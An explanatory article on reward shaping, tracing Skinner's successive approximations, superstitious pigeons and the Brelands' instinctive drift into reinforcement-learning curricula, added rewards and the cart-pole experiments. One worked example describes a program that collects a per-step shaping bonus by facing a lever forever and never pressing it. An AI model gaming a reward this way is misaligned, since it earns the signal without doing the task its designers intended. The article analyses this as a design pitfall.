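# Reward shaping: from Skinner's successive approximations to reinforcement learning, and how intermediate rewards distort what is learned

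## What does shaping mean for an animal and for a learning program?

Shaping is teaching a behaviour by rewarding small steps towards it. A trainer who wants a rat to press a lever can feed it at first for turning towards the lever, then only for walking up to it, then only for touching it, and finally only for pressing it all the way down. This way, she doesn't have to wait for the rat to press the lever by chance. The psychologist B. F. Skinner and his students shaped a pigeon by hand in 1943, and from the 1980s researchers applied the idea to reinforcement learning, the training of computer programs by numerical reward. There, shaping usually means adding rewards for intermediate progress to the reward for reaching the goal. These extra rewards can make a hopeless learning problem easy, but the program may also learn to collect them without ever reaching the goal.

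### Operant conditioning

Operant conditioning is learning from the consequences of behaviour. A response is a piece of behaviour, such as pressing a lever, and reinforcement is any consequence that makes the response more frequent afterwards. Food reinforces lever pressing in a hungry rat but may not in a rat that has just eaten its fill. If the trainer stops delivering food, the pressing dies away, usually gradually, which psychologists call extinction. Before the pressing stops, the animal tends to produce a burst of other behaviour, from which the trainer can select something closer to what she wants.

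Reinforcement can only strengthen what an animal already does, so a rat that never presses a lever can't earn food by pressing it. Shaping solves this by changing the criterion, the standard a response must meet to earn the reward. The trainer starts with a criterion the animal often meets. Once the animal meets it regularly, she raises it and stops rewarding the cruder response she had been reinforcing. Extinction then weakens that response, and the animal's behaviour shifts. Psychologists call this the reinforcement of successive approximations, and they call the behaviour at the end of the series the target behaviour.

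Delay is a second obstacle. Laud (2004) explains in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that as the link between an action and the food it eventually leads to becomes less immediate, the animal stops noticing the connection, and conditioning is less likely to work. Reinforcing each action separately keeps the delay short. Trainers shorten it further with a conditioned reinforcer, a signal such as a click that has become rewarding because food has regularly followed it. The click can mark the exact moment of a good movement, with the food arriving a little later.

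### States, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning keeps the idea of learning from consequences, but the learner is a program, called an agent, and the reward is a number instead of food. At each step of its task, the agent is in some state, a description of its current situation, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard. It takes an action, receives a reward, and enters a new state. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and learning means improving that rule. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. As Laud notes, it can learn what an action does and what the result is worth only by trying it.

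Going for the largest next reward would be a poor rule, since a move that earns nothing now may open the way to a large reward later. The agent therefore tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from the present moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from time t as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at time t and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps ahead is worth 0.99¹⁵ now, or about 0.86. The same reward 17 steps ahead is worth about 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. With γ = 0 it cares about the next reward and nothing else. Murphy also reads γ as an assumption about how long the task will last: at each step there is a probability of 1 − γ that everything ends. On that reading an agent with γ = 0.95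 expects to go on for something like 20 steps.

Outcomes usually depend partly on chance, so the agent has to work with average returns. The value of a state under a given policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. The value of an action in a state is the return it can expect if it takes that action first and then follows the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. A task can have several optimal policies, but they all have the same values. Given the optimal value of every action in every state, an agent can behave optimally by taking an action with the highest value in its current state.

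An example from Murphy has five cells in a row. An episode, or one run of the task, stops when the agent enters either end cell. Only one end gives a reward, of 1, and every other move gives 0. Suppose the agent is in the middle cell and γ is 0.9. A step towards the rewarded end has an optimal value of 0.9, because the reward comes on the next move. A step the other way has an optimal value of 0.9³, or 0.729, because the agent can still turn round and collect the reward two moves later. With γ = 1 both steps have a value of 1, so the agent can't use the values to choose between them. With γ = 0 both have a value of 0.

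A hungry rat finds food rewarding whatever the trainer intends. A program has no appetites, so its designer has to specify what is rewarded and by how much. These rewards, the discount factor γ, and how the environment responds to actions together determine which policies are optimal. Changing the rewards can therefore change the optimal policy, even if the designer didn't mean it to.

### Twenty correct choices in a row

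The simplest way to specify a goal is to reward the agent only for reaching it, for example with 1 for a winning move and 0 for every other move. This is the task reward, before anyone adds anything to help the agent learn. Researchers call a reward sparse when it is zero almost everywhere. A sparse reward can be very hard to learn from, even if it describes the goal perfectly, because the agent gets no feedback until it reaches the goal by chance.

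Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between left and right. One of the two is correct each time, a wrong choice ends the attempt, and only an attempt with all 20 correct earns a reward. An agent that knows nothing chooses at random, so it succeeds with a probability of (1/2)²⁰, or about once in 1,048,576 attempts. An attempt that fails at the twentieth choice earns zero, the same as one that fails at the first, so the rewards from failed attempts give the agent no basis for choosing between left and right at any step.

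Now pay the agent for each newly correct choice, and suppose that it learns a choice for good from a single reward. Suppose too that the attempt stops there, as a training session pauses while a pigeon eats. On each attempt the agent repeats the choices it has learned and guesses at the next one. It guesses right half the time, so each choice costs two attempts on average and all 20 cost about 40. (If the attempt may run on after a reward, the agent will sometimes learn several choices in one go, and the average falls to about 21.)

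Shaping has turned one search through a million combinations into 20 searches through two options each. Ten more choices would increase the attempts needed from a million to over a billion without shaping, but only from 40 to 60 with it.

The example overstates the benefit of shaping, though. A single reward is seldom enough for learning. Laud stresses that when the outcomes of actions are partly random, an agent has to sample the same state repeatedly before it can tell a good action from a lucky one. It also has to keep exploring, which means sometimes passing over actions it has already learned are good. If it makes each learned choice correctly only 95 per cent of the time, it will get through the first 19 and reach the twentieth in about 38 attempts out of 100. The comparison also puts the agent without shaping at a disadvantage by assuming that it learns only from rewards. An agent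 that kept track of how long its attempts lasted could work out the correct choices with no extra reward.

Even after a success, a learner has to work out which of its actions led to the reward. In the 20-choice task, a single success identifies every correct choice, because all of them had to be right. But when a robot finds the exit of a maze after 500 moves, some of the moves helped and many were detours, and one reward at the end does not separate them. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem, and Laud considers it perhaps the biggest challenge in reinforcement learning.

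His answer is to supply prior knowledge as rewards. A person looking for a room in an unfamiliar building already knows what lifts do, where stairwells tend to be and how room numbers relate to floors. A program that receives the same problem as a set of coordinates knows none of this, but a reward for reaching the right floor, for example, can supply some of it. Designers rarely know as much as they do in the 20-choice task, where anyone who can reward each correct choice already has the complete solution. More often, a designer has a hunch that certain states are promising.

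The 20-choice task is also forgiving because the agent cannot collect the same reward twice in one attempt. Each choice comes up only once, in a fixed order, so the agent can earn more only by getting further. In many other tasks, an agent can collect the same reward repeatedly.

### A moving criterion and an added reward

In *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2005) note that the word "shaping" has been used for a variety of methods, and they treat two as relevant to their work. One makes a single task gradually harder until it reaches its final form, and the other adds intermediate rewards that give the agent a more informative signal.

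Making the task gradually harder is close to what the rat's trainer does. She keeps the same lever and changes the standard for reward, whereas a designer may change the task itself, for instance by starting a robot next to its goal and later moving the start further away. Such a sequence of tasks or starting points is called a curriculum. Either way, the easy rewards stop once the learner no longer needs them. By the end of training, the learner faces the full task and is rewarded only for the target behaviour.

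An added reward has a different life. Laud describes a shaping function, F, which judges each transition from one state to the next and pays accordingly, alongside the task's own reward r. The agent then learns from

r′ = r + F

and F normally stays in force for as long as training lasts. *ARMS (2026)*, a paper on shaping for several agents that learn together, counts it as reward shaping even when F replaces r altogether. In the additive version the task reward is still there, but the agent receives a single number, and nothing in that number marks which part is the goal and which part is the help. The agent maximises the return on the sum.

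Suppose a program replaces the rat at the lever. Pressing the lever earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and there is no time limit. To guide the agent, the designer adds a reward of 0.1 for every step it spends facing the lever without pressing. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an agent that already faces the lever and presses it at once has a return of 1. An agent that faces the lever forever and never presses has a return of 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 10. The optimal policy under r′ is therefore to face the lever forever and never press it. A rat with a competent trainer could not keep getting food this way, because she would have stopped feeding it for facing the lever early in training.

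Withdrawing the early rewards determines which behaviour is rewarded at the end of training, but not what the learner will do. An animal may persist in an earlier behaviour, or stop responding when the criterion rises too fast. But the trainer is watching, and she can lower the criterion and try again. A designer who fixes the shaping reward F before training starts can't correct it until she looks at the result, and by then the agent may have had millions of steps in which to discover whatever behaviour F happens to reward.

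Konidaris and Barto warn that shaping rewards take significant design effort and may alter the optimal solution, causing unexpected behaviour. But rewarding each correct choice does no harm in the 20-choice task, and one family of added rewards, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The remaining question for both animals and programs is when rewards for intermediate steps help a learner reach the target behaviour and when they change what it finally learns to do.

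## How did Skinner shape behaviour, and where did the method fail?

In Skinner's early experiments, a machine fed the rats. In *A Case History in Scientific Method*, a 1955 address, Skinner recalls that he started with a long runway, grew tired of carrying each rat back to the start, and rebuilt the apparatus until the rat could deliver its own food. The lever was the first device that came to hand. Pressing it closed a switch, which made a magazine release a piece of food, and a pen recorded the press. He got his first extinction curve by accident, when the magazine jammed and a rat kept pressing without being fed.

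An apparatus like this can change the form of a response as well as its frequency. If only a hard press closes the switch, soft presses earn no food, and the experimenter can gradually stiffen the lever. Psychologists call this response differentiation. Skinner's *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938) has a chapter on it, which already uses successive approximation. But *A day of great illumination* (Peterson, 2004), a history of the discovery of shaping, dates the first time Skinner shaped a response by hand to 1943.

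### The pigeon in the flour mill

That year Skinner and two graduate students, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman, were working in a Minneapolis flour mill on a secret wartime project to guide weapons with pigeons. While they waited for the government to approve the next stage, they tried to teach a pigeon to bowl. The animal trainer Karen Pryor recounts in *When B.F. Skinner Discovered Shaping* that Skinner detached the switch of the automatic feeder and worked it himself. He fed the pigeon for looking at a small wooden ball, then touching it, then pecking it harder. Very soon the bird was knocking the ball all over the compartment.

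A lever registers only presses, so an animal gets no reward from the machine for looking at the lever or walking halfway to it. A person operating the feeder by hand can reward a look, and can change what counts from one second to the next depending on what the animal has just done. Seeing this done impressed Breland so much that he left academic psychology to train animals commercially, as Skinner says in a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2022) quotes from his *Cumulative Record*. Breland's business later produced the best-known evidence against the method.

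Skinner had the idea of shaping before he tested it. In a 1937 reply to the physiologists Jerzy Konorski and Stefan Miller, he gave the impression that he had taught rats to press a lever this way. According to Peterson's 2001 article *The World's First Look at Shaping*, Skinner admitted some 40 years later that he had never done so, but had been sure it was possible. He turned out to be right, but his readers in 1937 had no way of knowing that he was guessing.

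### Teaching a dog to touch a cupboard

Skinner explained the procedure to the general public in 1951 in *How to Teach Animals*, the *Scientific American* article where the word "shaping" first appeared in print. He asks the reader to find a hungry dog and choose a simple target behaviour, such as touching the handle of a low cupboard with its nose.

The trainer begins with the conditioned reinforcer. Skinner recommends a "cricket", a toy that makes a sharp click, because a delay of even one second destroys much of the effect of a reward. She tosses the dog small pieces of food, no more than one or two a minute, and once it eats them readily she sounds the cricket just before each toss. By now the dog will probably be begging. Clicking while it stares at her or jumps up would reward this, so she waits until it turns away. The click is ready for use when the dog goes to where the food lands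 as soon as it hears the sound.

After that she neither touches the dog nor talks to it. If it just sits, she clicks for any movement. Once it is moving about, she clicks when it turns towards the cupboard, then only when it comes nearer, and then only when its nose approaches the handle. Skinner says even a beginner usually needs no more than five minutes. Before teaching the dog anything else, she should stop rewarding the touch until the dog gives it up, or the old response will get in the way of the new one.

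Skinner's second exercise is to get a dog to hold its head high. A dog's head never stays at the same height for long. The trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall and clicks whenever the head rises above it. Lifts to that height become common, and so do some slightly higher ones that the dog rarely made before. When the trainer raises the line, the lower lifts no longer earn a click. This extinction makes the dog vary its lifts, and some of them clear the new line.

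Trainers also use the procedure on animals other than dogs. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, a study of shaping in captive animals, mentions zoos that have used it to take blood samples from grizzly bears and chimpanzees and to get antelopes to walk into crates.

### When to raise the criterion

Skinner warns that a trainer who withholds the click for too long may lose what she has already taught. A dog that has learned to face the cupboard and then earns nothing for it will start to look elsewhere, and the trainer has to go back to rewarding it for facing the cupboard. This limits how fast she can raise the criterion, but Skinner leaves her to find the limit herself.

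Tong, Murthy and Reddy (2025), in *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior*, looked for that limit using simulated learners instead of animals. Their learner has to perform a sequence of actions, as in the 20-choice task, but it can forget what it has learned. A simulated teacher starts by rewarding the first action alone. Each time the learner's success rate passes a threshold, the teacher requires one more action in the sequence before giving the reward.

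Suppose a learner gets each of five actions right 95 per cent of the time and earns a reward only when all five are right, which happens on about 77 attempts in 100. The teacher then requires a sixth action, which the learner has a 15 per cent chance of performing. Rewards drop to about 12 in 100, and on another 66 attempts the learner performs all five old actions correctly but gets nothing. Extinction therefore begins, and in the simulations it proceeds from the latest action back to the earliest.

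The learner's recovery depends on how soon it finds the new action. When simulated learners had about an 18 per cent chance of finding it at each new step, they lost some ground after every rise in the requirement and then regained it. At about 14 per cent, they lost the earlier actions too, and progress stalled. A fairly small increase in step size was enough to turn steady progress into collapse, at least when the teacher never returned to an easier step.

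The best teachers in these simulations often returned to easier levels. Tong and colleagues derived a simple rule from their behaviour: raise the difficulty when the success rate is high, leave it alone while the rate is still improving, and lower it when the rate starts to fall. Experimenters already do something like this using their own judgement. Mice learning to run down a virtual corridor often have to return to an earlier stage when they become confused, and their training can take months. Very small steps don't solve the problem, because the teacher needs several attempts at each level to tell whether the learner has mastered it, and with enough levels this checking takes up most of the training. Tong and colleagues have not yet tested their rule on an animal.

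An older rule sets the criterion from the animal's own recent performance. John Platt described this percentile schedule in 1973, and Gregory Galbicka argued in 1994 for using it in applied work. The trainer keeps a record of the last m responses, ranks them from worst to best, and rewards the next response if it beats the one at rank k. She chooses k with the formula

k = (m + 1)(1 − w)

where w is the proportion of responses she wants to reward. The reasoning takes only a few steps. If the animal's behaviour is steady and each response is independent of the last, a new response is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in a ranking that includes it. It beats rank k if it takes one of the top m + 1 − k places, and the chance of that is 1 − k/(m + 1). Setting this chance equal to w gives the formula.

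With m = 9 and w = 0.3, k is 7. Suppose a dog's last nine head lifts, sorted by height, reached 40, 42, 43, 45, 46, 47, 49, 51 and 54 centimetres. The seventh is 49, so a lift to 50 earns a click and a lift to 48 doesn't. The new lift then replaces the oldest one in the record, so the criterion rises as the dog improves. If the dog tires and its lifts get lower, the criterion falls without the trainer having to decide when to go back a step, and the dog still earns food for roughly three lifts in ten.

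The rule needs a scale on which any two responses can be compared, which is easy to find for height or duration but not for a dance step. In the therapy that *Improving social gaze behavior in fragile X syndrome* describes, for example, an observer used percentile-schedule software to record how long children looked at the therapist's face. The rule also stops working once every lift reaches the target height. No lift can then beat the others, so the rewards stop and the trainer has to switch to a fixed criterion.

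People can raise the criterion for a reward without meaning to. Skinner's example is a busy mother who answers her child only when it raises its voice. The child gets louder, she grows used to the new level and stops responding to it, and the child gets louder still. Her attention is the reward, and her growing tolerance steadily raises the criterion, as a trainer would. Skinner's remedy is to answer the quiet requests and never the unpleasant ones.

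Shaping also includes no check that the steps lead to a good outcome. *An experimental acquisition of maladaptive behavior by shaping* (1993) describes two rats that learned to jump onto a platform and then, for further rewards, to stretch their noses down over the edge, until they lost their balance and fell. The study shows that an animal can keep meeting a series of small criteria until it harms itself, though two rats are too few to show how often this happens.

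### Agnes and the stripes

In the 1951 article Skinner wrote confidently about shaping dogs, but Peterson thinks Skinner had probably never shaped one or seen anyone else do it. Joseph Roddy, a sceptical writer for the magazine *LOOK*, brought a young Dalmatian called Agnes to Skinner's laboratory and asked him to train her to run up a wall.

Skinner used the photographer's flash as the conditioned reinforcer. He first paired it with cubes of beef, which also got Agnes used to the light. Each flash could then reward a jump as the camera photographed it. He put horizontal stripes on the wall, rewarded her for raising her head to one of them, and then moved on to the next stripe up. Within 20 minutes Agnes was running up the wall. *LOOK* published the pictures in May 1952.

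Peterson attributes some of this to luck, because Dalmatians are notorious for jumping up, and doubts that every breed would have jumped as high within 20 minutes. Skinner had told his readers that all normal dogs learn about equally well by this technique, but one Dalmatian trained to jump is weak evidence for that claim.

The stripes may have been a second piece of luck. Skinner put them up to help him judge the height of each jump, but Peterson thinks the photographs suggest that they had also come to control Agnes's jumping, and that she was aiming at the highest stripe. While the stripes were on the wall, a dog that had learned to jump higher would have earned the same flashes as one that had learned to jump at stripes. Testing Agnes at a bare wall might have shown which she had learned. Peterson's interpretation is plausible, but it rests only on the photographs. Modern trainers deliberately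 teach a dog to touch a target and then move the target up the wall. Peterson guesses that this would have taken five or ten minutes.

In 1957 Skinner and W. H. Morse reported that stimuli that happen to be present when a reward arrives can gain strong control over behaviour. Skinner had been making a similar argument about responses for almost a decade.

### Food on a clock

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner described an experiment in which hungry pigeons received food regardless of what they did. He put them in a cage one at a time, and a clock swung a food hopper into place for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds. Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly in counting them. One turned anticlockwise about the cage, another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads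 and bodies like pendulums.

According to Skinner, the bird happens to be doing something when the hopper arrives. It then repeats that action more often, so it is more likely to be doing it when the hopper next arrives. If the intervals are short, a few coincidences are enough to establish the response before extinction can remove it.

One bird's ritual began as a sharp turn of the head and gradually grew into a hop from one foot to the other. When Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it largely stopped. The hop returned when he restarted the timed feeding. But after he extinguished it a second time and restarted the feeding, the bird began walking about the cage instead and never hopped again. This is roughly what one would expect if the behaviour depended on accident. The differences between birds also suggest accident, since a habit common to the species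 should look much the same in every bird. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, a review of this research, lists these differences among Skinner's main arguments.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and recorded the birds' behaviour in much more detail. Four pigeons received free food, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, in daily sessions for weeks. An observer pressed buttons to log each bird's behaviour second by second.

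The log recorded two kinds of behaviour. Soon after eating, the birds turned, flapped, sidestepped along the wall or pecked at the floor, with a good deal of variation between birds. These activities resembled Skinner's rituals, but they were usually over well before the next food came, so accidental rewards can hardly have kept them going. Later in the interval, each bird settled into one activity that lasted until the food arrived. On the 12-second clock, all four birds ended up pecking at the wall that held the feeder. If accidental rewards had produced this behaviour, different birds should have settled on different responses. Making the food depend on a peck at a key changed the overall pattern very little.

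Skinner was not persuaded. In a later passage, reproduced on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* page, he says he is "quite sure of my original observation" and has often repeated it in lectures. But Staddon and Simmelhag had seen strange behaviour in their pigeons too. They disputed its cause, and repeating the demonstration doesn't explain why food so seldom coincided with the turning and flapping. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) still named accidental reward as one of the two predominant explanations. The other was stimulus substitution, the idea that an animal comes to treat a signal for food as if it were the food.

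That second idea comes from Pavlovian conditioning, in which a signal that regularly precedes food starts to produce food-related behaviour, whether or not the behaviour achieves anything. Key pecking, which experimenters had usually taught by shaping, is one example. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes how Brown and Jenkins lit up a key shortly before delivering grain, without requiring the pigeons to do anything. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the key within 160 trials, and most of them began between the 20th and the 40th. The procedure is called autoshaping, although the experimenter does not reward successive approximations. Staddon and Simmelhag also cite an experiment by Williams and Williams in which pigeons kept pecking even though a peck turned the light off and cancelled the food for that trial.

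This makes the pigeon's peck a rather easy test of shaping. Skinner's student Charles Ferster thought the peck was an excellent response for studying how often an animal acts. *Pigeon in a Box* reports that he also warned it was unsuitable for studying how an animal's movements change form, because pigeons arrive in the laboratory with the movement already well formed.

### The raccoon that would not let go

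After leaving Skinner's laboratory, Keller Breland went into business with his wife Marian, training animals for zoos, shop displays, fairs and television. By 1961 they had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, but they had also had many failures. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), whose title is a critical play on Skinner's *The Behavior of Organisms*, describes some of them.

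The Brelands tried to train a raccoon to drop coins into a metal box. It easily learned to pick up a coin, but when they introduced the box, it had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it and collecting its food. When they then asked for two coins at a time, the raccoon spent minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse even though it brought the raccoon no food, and the Brelands gave up on the exhibit.

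Pigs trained to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank did well for weeks or months, then slowed down. A pig would hurry to fetch a coin but, on the way back, repeatedly drop it, root it along with its snout and toss it in the air. Eventually it took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough food in a day. The trainers suspected that the pig wasn't hungry enough, but making it hungrier only strengthened the rooting. They saw the same decline in one pig after another.

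The Brelands called this instinctive drift. Raccoons rub and wash their food, pigs root for theirs, and in each case the trained response gave way to the species' usual feeding behaviour. A better reward would fix the program that faces its lever forever, but the pig's trainers were already rewarding the right behaviour, and rooting only delayed the pig's food.

The pig had to deliver four or five coins for each portion of food, so most of its deliveries had no immediate reward. This may have made the problem worse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the raccoon began clutching its coin when a single deposit still earned food.

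Pavlovian conditioning explains somewhat more. A coin regularly followed by food becomes a signal for food, and the animal starts handling it accordingly. Staddon and Simmelhag thought this a better account than reward alone, though still not fully satisfactory. The Brelands' chickens suggest one reason for their doubt. The birds had to peck plastic capsules off a slide, and did so neatly when a trainer placed the capsules there by hand. Once the capsules rolled down the slide instead, many of the birds started grabbing and shaking them, and at least a fifth never mastered the task. The capsules had led to food in both stages, so the pairing with food doesn't by itself explain why rolling mattered so much. The Brelands thought the birds were treating the capsules like seed pods or insects.

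The Brelands blamed three of psychologists' unstated assumptions: that an animal comes to the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that any response can be attached to any stimulus about equally easily. Shaping doesn't require any of these assumptions, as long as the trainer knows what the animal tends to do. In a later experiment, *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997), the robot started with innate behaviours that shaping then modified.

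Laboratory researchers responded by trying to reproduce the misbehaviour. In *A study of misbehavior*, Boakes, Poli and colleagues (1978) trained rats to drop steel ball bearings down a hole for food or water. Much like the raccoon with its coins, many of the rats were slow to let go, and they often tried to chew the ball bearings first.

The misbehaviour might still have been ordinary learning from careless rewards, since a person who shapes by hand could reward a bit of chewing without noticing it. In *Algorithmic shaping and misbehavior in the acquisition of token deposit by rats* (1989), Midgley, Lea and Kirby had an experimenter code what the rat did while a computer program decided which responses to reward. The program did about as well as a human trainer. It shaped eight of ten rats in the first experiment and all five in the second, and the median number of sessions was the same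 as for a group shaped by hand. The rats still handled and chewed the ball bearings excessively, even though the records showed that the program had been rewarding those responses less, so careless rewards can't explain the misbehaviour.

The Brelands kept using conditioning, but they learned to design their exhibits around the animals' own tendencies. A chicken that played miniature baseball by pulling a loop to swing a bat would chase the ball wildly if it could reach the field, so they kept it in a cage beside the field. They also wanted a chicken to stand still on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds, but more than half the birds they tried began to scratch at the floor, so they made the scratching part of the exhibit. The chicken pulled a loop to start a tune, stepped onto a disc and scratched round and round until the feeder opened, and visitors saw a chicken dancing to a jukebox. It only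 had to stay on the disc for 15 seconds to get its food, yet it could make more than 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a three-hour working day.

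## How was shaping carried into reinforcement learning?

Skinner could make a rat's task harder by stiffening the lever, and he could feed a pigeon for looking at a ball it had not yet hit. Researchers who trained programs used both ideas, though mostly in separate projects. Some started the learner on an easy version of the task and made it harder in stages, without changing the reward. Others kept the task the same and rewarded the learner for signs of progress.

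### A shorter track

In *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (1985), Selfridge, Sutton and Barto taught a program to balance a pole on a simulated cart. A hinge joins the foot of the pole to the cart, and 50 times per simulated second the program pushes the cart left or right with the same force each time. A trial ends in failure when the pole falls over or the cart hits a stop at either end of its track. Failure is the only feedback the program gets, and it usually follows a long run of pushes, any of which could have caused it.

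To keep the problem small, Selfridge and colleagues divided situations into 162 regions, according to the position and speed of the cart and the angle and speed of the pole. The program had to learn which way to push in each region. It also learned which regions tended to come before a failure, and began to avoid those too. They counted the task as learned once the program had kept the pole up for 10,000 steps, or 200 seconds, and measured learning by the number of failures before that.

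A program that started on a 2-metre track failed more than 250 times on average. Another approach started the program on a 4.8-metre track and shortened it to 4, 3 and finally 2 metres, each time after the program reached the 10,000-step standard. This took 64 failures on the longest track, then 4, 9 and 5 on the others, for a total of 82. The penalty for failing was the same throughout. The longer track presumably helped because it left more room for the program's clumsy early corrections before the cart hit a stop.

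Selfridge and colleagues also changed the pole:

| Final task | Failures when starting from scratch | Failures when starting with the standard task |
|---|---|---|
| Track of 2 m instead of 4.8 m | more than 250 | 64 + 4 + 9 + 5 = 82 |
| Pole with two-thirds of the length and mass | 119 | 67 + 6 = 73 |
| Pole with ten times the mass | 86 | 68 + 20 = 88 |

The heavy pole is an exception, because a designer who only needs a program for that pole gains nothing by starting with the light one. Training on the light pole first takes 88 failures in total, compared with 86 for training on the heavy pole from the start. But if the program can already balance a light pole and the load then changes, it adapts after 20 failures instead of 86. Selfridge and colleagues were interested in both situations. They called the second one tracking, because the learner has to follow a task that changes without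 warning, as a robot's task does when its bearings wear.

The paper doesn't report how many runs went into each average or how much the results varied. But the standard task appears in all three rows, with averages of 64, 67 and 68, so the averages seem reliable to within a few failures. The savings on the short track and the short pole are far larger than that. Counting only failures makes the curriculum look somewhat better than it is, because every stage ends with a successful trial of 10,000 steps that isn't counted. The four-track sequence includes four of these trials and direct training only one.

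Selfridge and colleagues attribute the savings to what Marvin Minsky and Selfridge called the mesa phenomenon in 1961, after the flat-topped hills. If the only feedback is whether the learner failed, a slightly better way of pushing often gets the same feedback as the old one, so the learner has no slope to follow. An easier task can lead it to a better starting point for the hard one, and the designer can set up the easier task without knowing how to balance a pole.

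The trainer does have to know which tasks are easier, and this isn't always obvious. A shorter pole is harder to balance than a longer one because it falls faster, just as a pencil is harder to balance than a broom.

### Starting next to the goal

*Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem* (Randløv, 2000) treats changes to a task's physics as a form of shaping. A reverse curriculum instead changes where the agent starts. The agent begins next to the goal, where it soon succeeds by chance, and the designer moves the start further back as the agent improves. Animal trainers do something similar when they teach the last action of a sequence first.

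In the task of 20 choices between left and right, the designer would first start the agent at the twentieth choice. It guesses right half the time, so it gets the task reward after two attempts on average. She then starts it at the nineteenth choice, where it has to guess, but it already knows what to do at the twentieth. If it again learns a choice permanently from a single reward, working back through all 20 choices takes about 40 attempts. Rewarding each newly correct choice also took about 40, but this method adds no rewards, and the designer doesn't need to know which choices are correct as long as she can start the agent late in the sequence.

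She could also move the start back several choices at a time. If she adds k new choices, the agent guesses them all correctly with probability (1/2)ᵏ, so each stage takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, and there are 20/k stages. In practice she would also want to check that the agent has mastered each stage before she begins the next, so the last column of this table allows 10 attempts per stage for checking.

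| New choices per stage | Stages | Attempts to learn | Attempts including checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 240 |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 140 |
| 4 | 5 | 80 | 130 |
| 5 | 4 | 128 | 168 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,048 | 2,068 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,586 |

Very small steps waste effort on checking, but steps that are too large are much worse because the learner has little hope of guessing correctly. Anything from two to five choices per stage works reasonably well, so the designer doesn't have to find the perfect step size.

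A reverse curriculum requires a way to put the learner near the goal. In a simulator, this means setting a few numbers. A real robot may need someone to carry it there, a chore like the one that led Skinner to rebuild his runway. The starting positions must also be ones the learner will later reach by itself. A robot arm that always starts with a key lined up in front of a lock may learn the last centimetre of the movement very well but still fail when it reaches the lock from an awkward angle.

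### When easier tasks don't help

A learner can get stuck on an easy task because the designer's standard for moving on is too strict. Suppose an agent makes each choice it has learned correctly 95 per cent of the time, because it keeps exploring. Each stage adds one choice, and the designer moves the agent on when it succeeds in at least 90 per cent of a long run of attempts. With two choices, it succeeds in 0.95², or about 90.3 per cent, and just passes. With three, it succeeds in about 85.7 per cent and stays at that stage forever, even though it has nothing left to learn there. The designer could lower the standard for longer sequences or switch off exploration during tests.

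A task can also become too easy to teach anything. This matters for language models, programs that produce text, because they now learn partly from large sets of problems with checkable answers. In one common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and the training program compares each attempt with the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all of them fail, there is no difference to learn from. With eight attempts per group, this happens less than once in 100 times if the model solves the problem half the time. If it solves the problem 99 per cent or only 1 per cent of the time, about 92 groups in 100 are useless. Problems of medium difficulty therefore teach the most per attempt, but the designer has to keep replacing them because they become easy as the model improves.

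A learner can also forget earlier tasks as it trains on new ones. Selfridge and colleagues changed the forces on their cart from 10 newtons each way to 12 one way and 8 the other, which was roughly like tilting the track. A program that had learned to cope with one tilt did badly on the opposite one. The researchers then switched the tilt back and forth several times, training the program to the full standard after each switch, until it could balance the pole under both tilts without failing. The program had no input for the tilt, so it had to find one set of pushes that worked for both. Training on each tilt just once would not have been enough. A designer who never returns to the earlier tasks may not notice that the learner has forgotten them.

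The tilted track also shows that two tasks can look almost identical and still require different behaviour. Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto (2012) note that it is unclear which sequences of problems allow a learner to transfer its skills, or even which ones make transfer necessary. Their approach assumes that related tasks share some features, and that an agent can transfer what it has learned about them. A robot that has learned that a beacon gets brighter near the exit of one maze can use this in another maze with a beacon, where a memorised list of turns would be useless.

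Konidaris and Barto used a series of tasks to produce shaping rewards. Their agent practises on relatively easy tasks and learns to predict how promising a new state is. In a later, harder task, these predictions serve as intermediate rewards, so the designer doesn't have to write them by hand. But the easy tasks have to resemble the hard one, because predictions that are wrong for the hard task will reward the wrong states.

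### Robots with pucks

*Training and Tracking in Robotics* also includes a small experiment with an added negative reward. Selfridge and colleagues wanted the program to balance the pole while keeping it more than one degree from vertical, although a balanced pole naturally spends much of its time closer than that. They added a penalty for being within one degree, set at a tenth of the penalty for failing, and the share of time the pole spent there fell from 22 to 8 per cent. A larger penalty reduced it further, but the program also failed more often, because the penalty for hitting the stops was now smaller by comparison.

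The size of the penalty shows why. If the program receives it at every step, ten steps in the forbidden region, or a fifth of a second, add up to about the same penalty as a complete failure. Doubling the penalty would cut this to five steps. The extra penalty was meant to refine how the program balanced the pole, but the program traded off avoiding it against keeping the pole balanced.

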